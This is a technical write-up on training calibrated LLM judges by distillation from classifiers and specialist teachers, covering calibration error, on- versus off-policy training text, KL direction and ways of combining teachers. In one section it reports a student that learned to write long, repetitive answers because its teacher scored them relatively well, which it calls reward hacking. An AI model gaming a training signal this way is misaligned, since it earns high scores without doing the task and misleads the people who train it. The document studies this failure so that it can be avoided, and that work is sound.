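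The ECE of Qwen3-14B's stated confidence fell from 0.178 to 0.024 on the kind of question used in training, and from 0.542 to 0.113 on three other test sets. A very small classifier can therefore teach a language model to state better-calibrated probabilities without reinforcement learning.

Xi and colleagues also compared a separate target for each text with a single target for each question, the classifier's average over 20 texts. The single target improved the ECE on the three other test sets, from 0.113 to 0.099 for Qwen3-14B and from 0.140 to 0.089 for a second model, although the two-critique example suggests that it should do harm. It probably helped because the classifier could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones to the same question, so the differences between its targets were mostly noise. A judge of code differs because a critique that finds the missing conversion contains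 decisive evidence.

The same experiments show that training only the verdict can leave it inconsistent with the text before it. Xi and colleagues tested ConfTuner, an existing method that trains only the final confidence. About 22% of its responses also stated a confidence during the reasoning, and in 28% of those the two numbers differed by more than 20 points. Xi and colleagues avoided this by also changing the numbers inside the reasoning and discarding texts whose wording no longer fitted the new numbers. With their method, the share with such a gap was 0.1%. For a judge, the equivalent failure would be a critique that calls the dosage script dangerous, followed by a low probability of "unsafe".

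The source of the target also mattered more than its accuracy. The fraction of a model's sampled answers that were correct was a more accurate label than the classifier's probability, but training on it gave an ECE of 0.227 on the other test sets, twice as high as training on the classifier's probability. Xi and colleagues suggest that a student can learn the classifier's probabilities because they come from the model's own activations, whereas it can only memorise variation that those activations do not reflect. A separate BERT-sized safety classifier may therefore be a worse teacher than its calibration suggests. Developers could instead build each specialist as a small classifier on the student's activations, although it can then miss whatever the student misses.

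### Using the classifier's probability as a reward

RLCR needs true labels, whereas a classifier can also assess cases that nobody has labelled. Averaging the Brier penalty over the classifier's uncertainty, treating the label as 1 with probability q, removes the need for true labels but has the same flaw as verdict matching, because the best verdict is always q. A critique that ends at p_z gets a penalty of (p_z − q)² + q(1 − q). In the two-critique example, q is 0.60 and the critiques end at 0.95 and 0.25, both 0.35 away from q. The critique that finds the fault and the one that misses it therefore get the same penalty, 0.36, while a critique that ends at 0.60 gets only 0.24.

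Rewarding the judge with the classifier's probability for the verdict the judge chose would be worse for calibration. "Unsafe" would always earn 0.60 and "safe" 0.40, so the judge would learn to answer "unsafe" every time. Both rewards fail because the classifier reads only the case. A classifier that also read the critique could reward a critique highly for finding the fault.

Agnihotri and Kapoor used a reward of this kind to train a mathematics solver, not a judge. Their classifier reads the problem and the whole solution, including the reasoning, and returns the probability that the final answer is correct. They asked each question with the options in both orders, averaged the results, and then applied Platt scaling fitted on 1,024 labelled solutions from other models. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.074 on solutions the solver wrote during training. The same underlying language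 model had an ECE of 0.141 when asked for an answer letter instead.

The reward worked less well on hard problems, where a reliable classifier is also most important for training a judge. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the untrained student mostly got wrong, the classifier gave the student's solutions an average 28% probability of being right, but only 17% were. Accuracy on the standard test still rose by 1.9 points, to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% after training with the answer key.

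Their classifier can also estimate which step of a solution contains the first error, and this allows partial credit. For a text with n steps, the credit is the expected share of steps before the first error:

$$\text{progress} = P(\text{no error}) + \sum_{k=1}^{n} P(\text{first error at step }k)\,\frac{k-1}{n}$$

Suppose a critique of the dosage script has four steps, and the classifier assigns a probability of 0.2 to "no error" and 0.8 to the first error being in the third step. The progress is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 2/4 = 0.6. A critique that goes wrong in its first step would earn less, even if both reach the same false verdict. The reward is still one number for the whole text, but it can rank critiques that a reward for the verdict alone would score equally.

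### Evidence from search rankings

The best direct comparison between training with a reward and training to match a teacher's probabilities comes from *rerankers*, models that order search results. Prabhakar, Pan and Ankisettipalli (*On-Policy Distillation Meets Off-Policy GRPO*, 2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter student with a 4-billion-parameter teacher. The teacher works like a classifier because it rates each document separately, using the score it gives the token "Yes".

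The student also scores each document, and these scores determine the probability of each possible ranking. To sample a ranking, the student picks a document with probability proportional to e raised to its score, removes it from the list, and repeats. It samples eight rankings for each query. A program grades each ranking by how well it puts the documents the teacher prefers near the top, using nDCG@6, a measure from 0 to 1 that counts the first six places and gives more weight to higher ones. Training then makes the better rankings more likely.

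| Training of the student | Queries like those in training | Different kinds of query |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6972 | 0.7119 |
| Matching the teacher's scores for each list, offline | 0.7608 | 0.7212 |
| Matching the teacher's preferences between pairs, offline | 0.7514 | 0.7416 |
| Matching the teacher's probabilities on the student's rankings | 0.7476 | 0.7386 |
| The teacher's reward on the student's rankings | 0.7624 | 0.7670 |

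On queries similar to those in training, using the reward scored nearly the same as offline matching of whole lists. On different kinds of query, it scored 4.6 points higher, while matching the teacher's probabilities on the student's own rankings gained only 1.7 points. Replacing the soft rewards with hard labels reduced the score to 0.7365.

The advantage is smaller on a broader test of 126 tasks, where the reward led offline matching by 2.4 points and on-policy matching by 1.5. Prabhakar and colleagues ran most of their comparisons only once, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

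*DecisionRank* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result with an 8-billion-parameter student and a 27-billion-parameter teacher. It uses a different form of matching, in which the teacher reads the student's ranking and, at each place, gives a probability to every document not yet ranked. Training the student to match these probabilities beat a reward adapted from the earlier study on all four benchmarks, by 0.1 to 0.8 points. Rewards are therefore not always better than matching, and the details of the matching seem to matter. Feedback on each of the student's choices is more precise than a grade for the finished ranking.

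A teacher can train a very different student if it only has to score the student's output. Prabhakar and colleagues used the same teacher for three other students with different architectures, and all three improved. This result should carry over to judges, so a safety classifier could reward a judge with a different vocabulary from its own.

The gain would probably not be as large for a judge that chooses between "safe" and "unsafe". Ten documents can be ranked in more than 3.6 million orders, so a student's own rankings can differ greatly from the teacher's, whereas the judge has only two verdicts to try. The judge can also vary its critiques, but a classifier whose only input is the case can't be used to compare them.

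The study also provides no evidence about calibration. The reward uses only the order of the teacher's scores, so scores of 0.9 and 0.8 for two documents have the same effect as 0.6 and 0.1. The reward therefore discards the calibrated probabilities that the proposal is meant to pass on.

### Showing the classifier's output to a language-model teacher

A language model can turn the classifier's single number into a signal for every token. The developer adds a line to the teacher's prompt, such as "A calibrated safety classifier gives this answer a 0.93 probability of being unsafe." The student does not see it. If m is this message, x the case and y the student's text, the signal for token t is

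$$a_t = \ln q(y_t\mid x, m, y_{<t}) - \ln p(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})$$

In the dosage example, the message should lower the teacher's probability for "fine" after "units look". But the message doesn't mention pounds, so the teacher still has to find the fault itself. A teacher that relies on the number but can't find the fault may favour critiques that invent one, and the student would learn to invent faults too.

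The teacher language model might also ignore the 0.93 or treat it as certainty, so the calibration would be lost before distillation began. Developers could check for this by having the teacher judge labelled cases with the message in its prompt and measuring the ECE of its verdicts.

Su and colleagues used the same mechanism but gave their teachers written criteria, which explain how to judge a case rather than suggesting the verdict, as a classifier's output does. A teacher that knows more than the student can make the student overconfident. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) propose a remedy in *The Illusion of Certainty*. They have the student attempt each question several times, then write the share of correct attempts into the student's text as its confidence and into the teacher's prompt. If five of eight attempts are right, the confidence becomes 0.625. The teacher still guides the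 reasoning, but the student's own success rate determines its confidence.

Zhang and colleagues studied teachers that see worked solutions or feedback on the student's attempts. A classifier's output is a milder form of extra information, because the classifier computes it from the case, which the student also reads. A capable student could therefore learn to predict the classifier's output, but it could not predict the contents of a hidden answer key.

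### Replacing the classifier with a language model

The fourth method uses a specialist language model that shares the student's vocabulary, as Su and colleagues do, instead of a classifier. The original token-by-token loss then works unchanged.

A specialist of this kind also avoids the two-critique problem, because it reads the student's critique before giving its own probability for the verdict. It might give "unsafe" 0.95 after a critique that finds the missing conversion, but 0.40 after one that overlooks it, if that critique has partly misled the specialist. The target for the student's verdict therefore depends on the critique the student has written.

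This method takes more compute, because the specialist has to process thousands of tokens for each critique, and it complicates temperature scaling. Dividing all the specialist's scores by a temperature of 2 would change its probabilities for the words of the critique as well as for the verdict, making unlikely words look more acceptable. The developer should therefore scale only the verdict's scores and choose the temperature using critiques the student wrote, since the specialist will read those during training.

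Even a well-calibrated verdict has little influence on the loss, because the critique makes up nearly all of the text. Xi and colleagues faced a similar imbalance and gave the final confidence extra weight. Without the extra weight, the ECE of Qwen3-14B on the other test sets rose from 0.113 to 0.129.

A developer can also combine methods, because the critique and the verdict do not need the same teacher. A language-model specialist could supervise the critique while a separate term trains the verdict against the true label:

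$$L = L_{\text{critique}} + \lambda\,(p_z - y)^2$$

The weight λ keeps the other tokens from outweighing the verdict in training. For unlabeled cases, a calibrated classifier could supply the target for the student's average probability over several critiques. The student would then still learn from the classifier, but the critiques would not all have to end at the same probability.

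## Whether to train on the judge's own writing

On-policy distillation corrects a judge on critiques it has just written, but developers can also train it on its earlier critiques or a teacher's. For judges, "on-policy" can also describe the outputs they read. The training cases for a medical chatbot's judge are on-policy in this sense if they come from the chatbot it will judge, and off-policy if they come from an older one. The two choices are independent, so a judge could learn from its own new critiques of an old chatbot's answers.

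### Judges that write no critique

A judge that answers in a single forward pass, meaning one run through the network, has no writing of its own to train on. Luna-2 works this way, and so does the judge in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), whose prompt ends with "Answer Yes or No only". All that comes before the answer is the case x, so the distillation loss is

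$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x}\bigl[D\bigl(p(\cdot\mid x),\,q(\cdot\mid x)\bigr)\bigr]$$

where D is the forward or reverse KL between the student's probabilities p and the teacher's q. The loss for a critique also averages over the text the student writes, but here there is no such text. A program can calculate D exactly for two labels, so sampling verdicts from the student would only add noise. (A judge can still learn from its own outputs if they are longer than one word, as Prabhakar and colleagues' rerankers do with whole rankings.)

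For any judge, it matters which models wrote the outputs it reads. Singh and colleagues trained judges with 8 to 24 billion parameters to tell right answers from wrong ones. The answers came from older models, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and newer models, which solved 42% to 50%. Judges trained on the older models' answers to these problems were always less accurate on the newer models' answers than on the older models' answers. The newer models' mistakes may be harder to spot, but the training data also mattered, because retraining on newer answers consistently improved accuracy on them. Judges trained on newer answers were about as accurate on older answers as judges trained on the older ones, and sometimes more accurate.

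Those judges wrote explanations, but a classifier given the same answers would encounter the same change. The change is fastest when a judge's verdicts are used as a reward, because every update changes the model being judged.

### The argument for the judge's own writing

A judge trained only on a teacher's critiques gets no practice at continuing its own, like the novice in Lu's chess comparison who only watches grandmasters. If the teacher always checks units correctly, the judge never sees a critique that says "units look fine" about the faulty dosage script, so it never learns to notice that mistake a few sentences later and correct it. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use *exposure bias*.

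The problem grows with the length of the critique. Suppose each token has a one in a thousand chance of making the critique unlike any the teacher wrote. The chance that this never happens is about 90% for a 100-token critique, but only about 1% for one of 4,395 tokens, the average for Su and colleagues' final judge. The argument is therefore much weaker for a judge that writes two sentences before a one-word verdict.

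Instead of writing new critiques throughout training, the student can also write one set before training starts, which the developer then reuses. This stored text contains the student's original mistakes, but not those it picks up during training. The RM-OPD results don't show which kind of text is best, because Su and colleagues used only new student critiques. The pooled judge in their comparison also learned from critiques it had just written.

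### New student text compared with teacher text

In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) changed the source of the training text and kept the rest of the training fixed. In their main experiments, 1-billion-parameter students learned medical reasoning, science and arithmetic puzzles from 8-billion-parameter teachers. The best average accuracy was 72% with text newly written by the student and 73% with text written by the teacher. The direction of the KL divergence mattered more. Forward KL gave 71% to 73% across both kinds of text and both learning rates, while reverse KL gave 35% to 72%.

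The gradients help explain this. If s_v is the student's score for token v before conversion to a probability, then

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}{\partial s_v} = p(v)-q(v) \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}{\partial s_v} = p(v)\left[\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}-\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\right]$$

The forward KL gradient always lies between −1 and 1, and it is zero only where the student and teacher give a token the same probability. The reverse KL gradient is close to zero for any token the student almost never writes, even if the teacher gives that token a high probability. It can also become extremely large when the student often writes a token that the teacher gives almost no probability. Reverse KL therefore depends more on which text the student trains on, and it works better with text the student wrote.

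The same formulas apply to a one-word verdict. Suppose the student gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.999 and the teacher gives it 0.8. The forward KL gradient is 0.199 and the reverse KL gradient is 0.0055, so forward KL corrects the overconfidence about 36 times as strongly. A developer whose judge writes no critique still has to choose between forward and reverse KL, even without having to choose whose text to train on.

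When students trained on puzzles with three numbers were tested on harder puzzles with four, those trained on their own new text were 10% to 15% more accurate, with both forward and reverse KL. This matters for a general judge, which will get cases unlike its training data. Training on student text with reverse KL also kept students from picking up an irrelevant habit. When Piskorz and colleagues told the teacher to reason in Spanish, students trained this way mostly continued in English, while those trained with the other combinations of text and KL switched almost entirely to Spanish.

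None of these tasks involved judging, but the teachers' answers averaged 94 to 135 tokens, about the length of a short critique. In another experiment, on mathematics, answers averaged 622 tokens, and training on student text with reverse KL gave the best accuracy. Piskorz and colleagues ran each condition of that experiment only once and call the result suggestive.

### New student text compared with stored student text

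Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, compared new and stored student text on competition mathematics, using 17 pairs of teacher and student. The student wrote one answer to each of about 14,000 problems before training, and the teacher scored each answer once. At every step, a program recalculated the student's own probabilities, so the signal a_t still changed as the student learned. (The stored tokens no longer come from the current student, so the earlier derivation of a_t from reverse KL holds exactly only at the start.)

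Stored text gave higher final accuracy for 14 of the 17 pairs. The size of the advantage depended on how similar the two models were at the start. Zhao, Fu and colleagues measured similarity as the share of each model's 64 most likely tokens that were also in the other model's top 64, at each position in the student's text. The table shows five of the pairs.

| Student | Teacher | Overlap | Lead of stored text at the end |
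|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 62.5% | +9.5 points |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 63.4% | +13.1 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepCoder-14B | 73.9% | +1.5 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Polaris-7B | 86.8% | −2.6 points |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 | Its mathematics specialist | 89.3% | −0.1 points |

The suggested explanation is that training text is useful only if it is close to what both models would write. With a dissimilar teacher, a student training on its own new text writes longer and longer answers, and the later parts are unlike anything the teacher would write, so the teacher's probabilities there are a poor guide to good reasoning. Stored answers are usually shorter and stay closer to what the teacher would write. In support of this explanation, allowing longer answers during on-policy training hurt a student-teacher pair with low overlap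 but helped a pair with higher overlap.

For both pairs on which Zhao, Fu and colleagues tried teacher text, stored student text worked better, so the student's own mistakes still mattered. The mathematics experiments used reverse KL, which works poorly with teacher text, and this may explain why the result seems to contradict Piskorz and colleagues. Stored text also has to be reasonably good. It did worse than new text when the student was a base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions.

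The RM-OPD judges resemble the pairs with high overlap, because each specialist is a copy of the student's starting model with further reinforcement learning. One of those starting models is also the student in the Polaris row, where new text scored 2.6 points higher. Judges with such teachers may therefore gain a little from new critiques, although nobody appears to have tested this on judging. A developer can measure the overlap on a sample of critiques before choosing. The difference is likely to be smaller for short critiques, because the text has less room to drift.

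### When learning stops early

On-policy distillation can also stall while the student is still far from its teacher. In *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied seven student-teacher pairs on mathematics and code. In two pairs, the teacher was a copy of the student with further reinforcement learning, and in the other five it was a larger model. After 200 updates, the loss had fallen by an average of 96.2% with the copies but only 25.1% with the larger models. Students closed 71% to 77% of the accuracy gap to the copies, but only 13% to 48% of the gap to the larger models.

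For very small training steps, the loss L changes over training time τ as

$$\frac{dL}{d\tau} = -2\mu(1+\alpha)L, \qquad \mu=\frac{\lVert g\rVert^2}{2L}, \qquad \alpha=\frac{g\cdot h}{\lVert g\rVert^2}$$

Here g is the gradient of the loss on the text the student currently writes, and h is the extra gradient that arises because an update also changes what the student writes next. The loss can stop falling either because μ is small, meaning the gradient is weak compared with the remaining loss, or because α is close to −1, meaning the change in the student's text cancels the improvement.

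With the larger teachers, an estimate of μ fell roughly tenfold while more than 60% of the loss remained. At that point, each update removes about a tenth as large a share of the loss as before. The change in the student's text did not cancel the improvement on code, where 1 + α was positive at 19 of 20 checkpoints, but it may have slowed learning on mathematics, where 1 + α was positive at only 12 or 13 of 20.

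The cause of the weakening gradient is unknown. The estimate of μ also includes sampling noise, and a separate estimate of the gradient for code stayed fairly stable after the first 20 updates. It is also unclear whether new student text is the cause, since training on the teacher's answers did no better with any of the three larger teachers tested.

A judge whose teachers are copies of itself should be less prone to this failure. For a one-word verdict, the signal can vanish if the student is overconfident. In the earlier example, the reverse KL gradient was almost zero while the student was still far from the teacher, a problem that forward KL avoids.

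### When the student's text gets worse

A model can write bad text even when its loss is falling. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter base model on mathematics with a 4-billion-parameter teacher. By the end of training, 99.4% of the student's answers reached the length limit of about 8,000 tokens, and 38% were severely repetitive. Only 2.1% of the teacher's answers reached the limit, and none were severely repetitive.

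The teacher rarely writes repetitive text itself, but it gives such text relatively high probabilities when the student writes it, so training makes the student repeat itself more. This is a form of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task well. Leaving out answers that reached the length limit raised average accuracy by 3.08 points. A two-sentence critique leaves much less room for such repetition than one of 4,000 tokens.

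Cui and colleagues also found a limit to what students learn from their own text. In two successful runs, the trained students solved many competition problems more reliably, but they solved none that the untrained student couldn't solve within 1,024 attempts. A judge that never mentions units in its critiques may therefore never learn to check them from its own writing, however good the teacher is, but it could learn to from a few critiques written by the teacher.

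### Early and late tokens

The quality of the teacher's guidance also varies within a single text. In *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a 0.6-billion-parameter student learned about as much from the first 30% of the tokens in its answers as from all of them, and almost nothing from the last 30%. The experiments were mainly on mathematics, with some on code.

This seems to happen because the student's mistakes mislead the teacher. When the teacher had to finish an answer the student had started, it often reached the correct result from a short opening, but its accuracy fell quickly towards the student's as the opening grew longer. Zhao, Fu and colleagues found that later tokens did help when the text was stored, which fits this explanation because stored answers drift less.

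The proposed remedy multiplies the signal for each token by a weight that falls as disagreement builds up. For a text of n tokens, the weight is

$$w_t = 1-\frac{\sum_{k<t}|a_k|}{\sum_{k<n}|a_k|}$$

This weighting raised a 4-billion-parameter student's score on a mathematics competition by 6.9 points after ten updates and by 1.7 points at the end of training. But it gives the first token a weight of 1 and the last token a weight of 0. A judge's verdict comes at or near the end, so the weighting would remove nearly all of the training signal from the verdict. A developer who used it would need the separate verdict loss term described earlier.

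Small classifiers have an advantage here, because a bad critique cannot mislead a classifier that reads only the case.

Some evidence on position comes from judging itself. In *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) used one model as both teacher and student, but only the teacher's prompt included a human annotator's reason for preferring one of two answers. In 102 critiques averaging about 1,000 tokens, the words that named and defined the judge's criteria made up 16.7% of the tokens but 44.4% of the reverse KL. In the paper's examples, these words come in a list at the start. Early tokens may therefore matter in judging because they determine what the judge looks for, not only because later text drifts.

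Hong and colleagues then trained on 30% of the tokens in each critique. They left out the tokens where the annotator's reason had most reduced the teacher's uncertainty compared with the student's, because they suspected those tokens teach particular wordings. The table shows the average accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter judge on two benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on correct verdicts | 80.31% |
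| Distillation on all tokens | 80.17% |
| Distillation on a random 30% | 79.55% |
| Distillation on the selected 30% | 82.50% |

Training on a random 30% of the tokens worked almost as well as training on all of them, so much of the signal in a critique is redundant. But every method in the table used new student critiques, so the experiment doesn't show whether stored ones would have worked as well.

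### Costs

Suppose a developer has 10,000 cases and goes through them ten times, with one critique per case each time.

| Training text | Critiques to write | Passes to score them |
|---|---|---|
| New student text | 100,000 by the student | 100,000 |
| Stored student text | 10,000 by the student | 10,000 |
| Teacher text | 10,000 by the teacher | None, if the developer saves the probabilities |
| Verdict only | None | 10,000, on the cases alone |

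Generating the judge's critiques is usually the slow part of training. The RM-OPD settings allow up to 1,000 steps with 1,024 critiques each, or about a million critiques. Storing one critique for each of the 74,086 training cases would require about a fourteenth of that. Zhao, Fu and colleagues report that training on stored text was up to 11.4 times faster. Their new answers could be about 16,000 tokens long, so a judge with short critiques would probably save less time.

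The compute needed for scoring depends on the teacher's size. Processing a token takes about a third of the arithmetic of training a same-sized model on it, so a 7-billion-parameter teacher adds noticeably to the compute needed to train a 7-billion-parameter judge. A 210-million-parameter classifier needs only about 3% as much arithmetic per token as that teacher. If its input is only the case, it also needs to run just once per case, even when the student generates a new critique every time. With small classifiers as teachers, nearly all the extra compute for using new text is therefore spent generating that text with the student.

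## How to combine several teachers

The rule for how much each teacher counts on each case should depend on whether the teachers estimate the same thing. Three safety classifiers trained on different data all estimate the probability that the dosage answer is unsafe, so a developer can reasonably merge their estimates into one. A fact classifier, a code classifier and a safety classifier estimate the probabilities of three different faults, so averaging them does not produce a meaningful probability.

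### Averaging answers to the same question

Suppose three safety classifiers give an answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 of being unsafe. The arithmetic mean is 0.567. The geometric mean is the cube root of the product of the three probabilities, which is 0.476 for "unsafe" and 0.317 for "safe". Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.6.

A student that trains on all three classifiers learns one of these averages, and the direction of the KL divergence determines which. Let q_i be teacher i's probability of "unsafe", w_i its weight (the weights add up to 1) and p the student's probability. Apart from terms that don't depend on p, the forward KL loss is

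$$\sum_i w_i\,\text{KL}(q_i\,\|\,p) = -\bigl[\bar q\ln p + (1-\bar q)\ln(1-p)\bigr] + \text{const}, \qquad \bar q=\sum_i w_i q_i$$

This is the log loss for a single target of q̄, so the best p is the arithmetic mean. For reverse KL, the derivative of the loss with respect to p is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\sum_i w_i\ln\frac{q_i}{1-q_i}$$

It is zero when the student's log-odds equal the weighted average of the teachers' log-odds, which is the same as the geometric mean.

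*Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, September 2026) proves that the same holds for whole texts. Forward KL gives a weighted arithmetic mixture of the teachers' distributions over complete texts, and reverse KL gives their normalised weighted geometric mean. A teacher's weight on a case depends on how often the case appears in that teacher's share of the training data. On-policy distillation generally uses reverse KL, so using several teachers on the same case would normally produce the geometric mean.

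The two averages are close in the example above but can be far apart.

| Teachers' probabilities of "unsafe" | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 0.9, 0.6 and 0.0001 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.99, 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.82 |

In the middle row, one extremely confident teacher nearly determines the combined prediction under reverse KL. Di and colleagues show that even a teacher with a small weight can dominate in this way if it gives the right answer a low enough probability, whereas under forward KL the other teachers' contributions always remain. In the bottom row, reverse KL has the advantage that two uninformative teachers dilute the confident teacher's prediction less than they do under forward KL.

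The veto matters less for classifiers than for language models. If there are two labels, and an expert with weight 0.9 gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.99, a second teacher with weight 0.1 would have to give "unsafe" a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸ to bring the combined probability below one half. No sensibly calibrated classifier would do that. Language models do give individual tokens tiny probabilities, which is one reason to limit the signal from any one token, as Su and colleagues do.

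Reverse KL has a further problem with long texts, because the average over whole texts favours openings with many plausible continuations. In an example from Di and colleagues, an expert with a weight of 0.9 gives the correct first token a probability of 0.99, and a teacher with a weight of 0.1 gives every token the same probability. After the correct first token, the expert puts nearly all its probability on one token at each later position, but after the wrong one it spreads its probability evenly. By their formula, the correct token's probability in the average falls from 0.98 in a one-token text to about 0.85 at 40 tokens and below one half at about 70. Critiques can run to thousands of tokens. The simpler signal that Ma and colleagues and Su and colleagues use should avoid this problem because it treats each position separately, but a signal that adds up later tokens, like MiniLLM's,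 would not.

### Why the average is not calibrated

Neither average is safe to use without adjustment, even if every teacher is perfectly calibrated. *Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) showed that any weighted average of two or more distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated, except in trivial cases such as giving one forecast all the weight.

Calibrated teachers can use different information. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* gives the example of two political analysts, one in Russia and one in the United States, who each follow their local news. When they independently reach the same conclusion, their combined evidence for it is stronger than either analyst's alone, but an average of their probabilities doesn't reflect that.

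Suppose two safety classifiers each read 1,000 answers, half of them unsafe. One looks for faulty code and the other for missing warnings. Each gives 0.8 to 500 answers, of which 400 are unsafe, and 0.2 to the other 500, of which 100 are unsafe, so both are calibrated. If their errors are independent, the results are:

| Classifiers' probabilities | Answers | Actually unsafe | Average | True share |
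|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.8 | 340 | 320 | 0.8 | 0.94 |
| One 0.8, one 0.2 | 320 | 160 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Both 0.2 | 340 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.06 |

The average is underconfident whenever the classifiers agree. Its ECE is 0.096, while each classifier's is zero. Its Brier score, however, is 0.131, better than either classifier's 0.16, so averaging makes the probabilities more informative but less well calibrated. The geometric mean gives the same three probabilities in this example, so it is also underconfident when the classifiers agree.

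A short proof covers the general case for two teachers. If q is calibrated and y is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one, then the average of yq equals the average of q², because y averages q among the cases that get probability q. If the weighted average m = wq₁ + (1 − w)q₂ were also calibrated, the average of ym would have to equal the average of m². But for calibrated q₁ and q₂,

$$\mathbb{E}[ym]-\mathbb{E}[m^2] = w(1-w)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(q_1-q_2)^2\bigr]$$

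which is positive unless the teachers always agree. The more they disagree, the larger the error.

The same thing happens with forecasts of quantities. In an example from *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024), the average of three calibrated forecasts implies a typical squared error of 4.17, but the actual figure is 2.83.

Recalibrating the average fixes this. In the two-classifier example, doubling the average's log-odds correctly turns 0.8 into 0.94 and 0.2 into 0.06, and leaves 0.5 unchanged. This is temperature scaling with a temperature of 0.5, and it improves the Brier score to 0.118. Doubling is correct only because the two classifiers' errors are independent. Classifiers with nearly the same training data would make mostly the same errors, and their average would need little correction, so the developer has to fit the temperature on labelled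 cases. Ranjan and Gneiting propose a more flexible correction, which passes the average through a curve with two fitted parameters.

Averaging pushes predictions towards underconfidence, which can help if the teachers are overconfident. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, credits Hora with showing this in 2004. The same benefit could apply to specialists like those in RM-OPD, because a reward for correct verdicts favours certainty.

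A developer with several calibrated classifiers for one question should combine their outputs first, recalibrate the result, and train the student on that single target. Training the student on each classifier in turn would teach it the average of their outputs without the recalibration.

### Combining answers to different questions

Suppose an answer is acceptable only if it passes checks on facts, code and safety, and a calibrated classifier for each check gives it a 0.9 chance of passing. If the three outcomes are independent, the chance of passing all three is 0.9³, or 0.729. If they always agree, it is 0.9. If no answer fails more than one check, it is 0.7. Each classifier can be perfectly calibrated in all of these cases, so out of 1,000 such answers, from 700 to 900 could be acceptable.

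The code and safety faults in the dosage answer shouldn't be treated as independent, because the missing conversion from pounds causes both. The classifiers gave the answer a 0.03 chance of a factual error, a 0.88 chance of a code error and a 0.93 chance of being unsafe. The chance of at least one fault is therefore at least 0.93, the largest of the three, and would be 0.992 if the faults were independent. The average is only 0.61, so a judge trained to predict the average would greatly underestimate the chance that the answer has a fault.

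Estimating the overall probability requires labels for whole answers, which show how often the faults occur together. Calibrating each classifier more carefully does not provide that information. A general judge can do without these labels as long as each prompt names one criterion and only that criterion's teacher supplies the target, but it needs them when an operator asks for a single overall verdict.

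### Routing each case to one teacher

The usual way to avoid averaging is routing, as in RM-OPD, where each case's domain label determines its teacher. In the theorem above, that teacher has weight 1 and the others have weight 0.

Routing assumes that the domain's specialist is the best teacher for every case in the domain. *Learn from Whoever Is Right* (He, Li et al., 2026) tested this on multiple-choice questions in chemistry, materials science and physics. The specialist in a question's own subject answered 52.9% of the questions correctly, but at least one of the three specialists was right on 65.7%. So on about one question in eight, the chosen teacher was wrong while another specialist was right.

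A case can also belong to more than one domain. The dosage answer belongs to both code and safety, and routing it to the code specialist would leave out the safety specialist. Many collections of training cases have no domain labels at all.

Teachers can interfere with each other even when routing is correct, because all their updates change the same student. In *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) distilled pairs of specialists into one student. The student generally did as well on mathematics and code when the two were distilled together as when they were distilled separately. When medicine was combined with either of them, medical accuracy was lower than when the student learned from the medical teacher alone, and the gradients conflicted in a large share of the network's layers. This weakens one of the main arguments for training specialists separately,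 because the interference can return during distillation.

Tian and colleagues reduce it by having another domain's teacher score the same text. A token gets more weight in the update if both teachers rate it higher than the original model does, or both rate it lower, and less weight if they disagree. A second step removes part of any update that would raise the other teacher's loss. In the high-conflict settings, the method raised medical accuracy by 5.6 to 8.8 percentage points over plain routing. Nobody seems to have tried the method on a judge, where the domains may conflict less. For instance, adding safety to RM-OPD lowered the distilled judge's mathematics score by only about 1 point.

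Routing also leaves in place the imbalance between long and short answers that Su and colleagues corrected by reweighting. *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) instead averages the loss within each text, then over each teacher's texts, then over the teachers, so that a teacher's weight in the loss does not depend on the length or number of its texts.

### Weighting the teachers at every token

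*Distill What You Trust* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaces domain labels with weights that change from token to token. Its method, TrustMOPD, is for specialists trained by reinforcement learning from the same starting model. It assumes that a specialist is most useful where that training changed its predictions most.

At each position in the student's text, the program takes the log ratio between teacher k's probability and the starting model's for every token v in the vocabulary V. It subtracts the average log ratio and measures the size of what remains:

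$$d_k(v)=\ln\frac{q_k(v)}{q_{\text{ref}}(v)}-\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{u}\ln\frac{q_k(u)}{q_{\text{ref}}(u)}, \qquad \rho_k=\sqrt{\sum_v d_k(v)^2}$$

The raw sizes are not comparable between teachers, because some training runs change a model more than others. On mathematics prompts, the code teacher had moved further from the starting model than the mathematics teacher had, with averages of 6.33 and 4.08. The program therefore divides each size by the teacher's average μ_k over a fixed sample of prompts and turns the results into weights:

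$$w_k=\frac{(\rho_k/\mu_k)^{\gamma}}{\sum_j(\rho_j/\mu_j)^{\gamma}}$$

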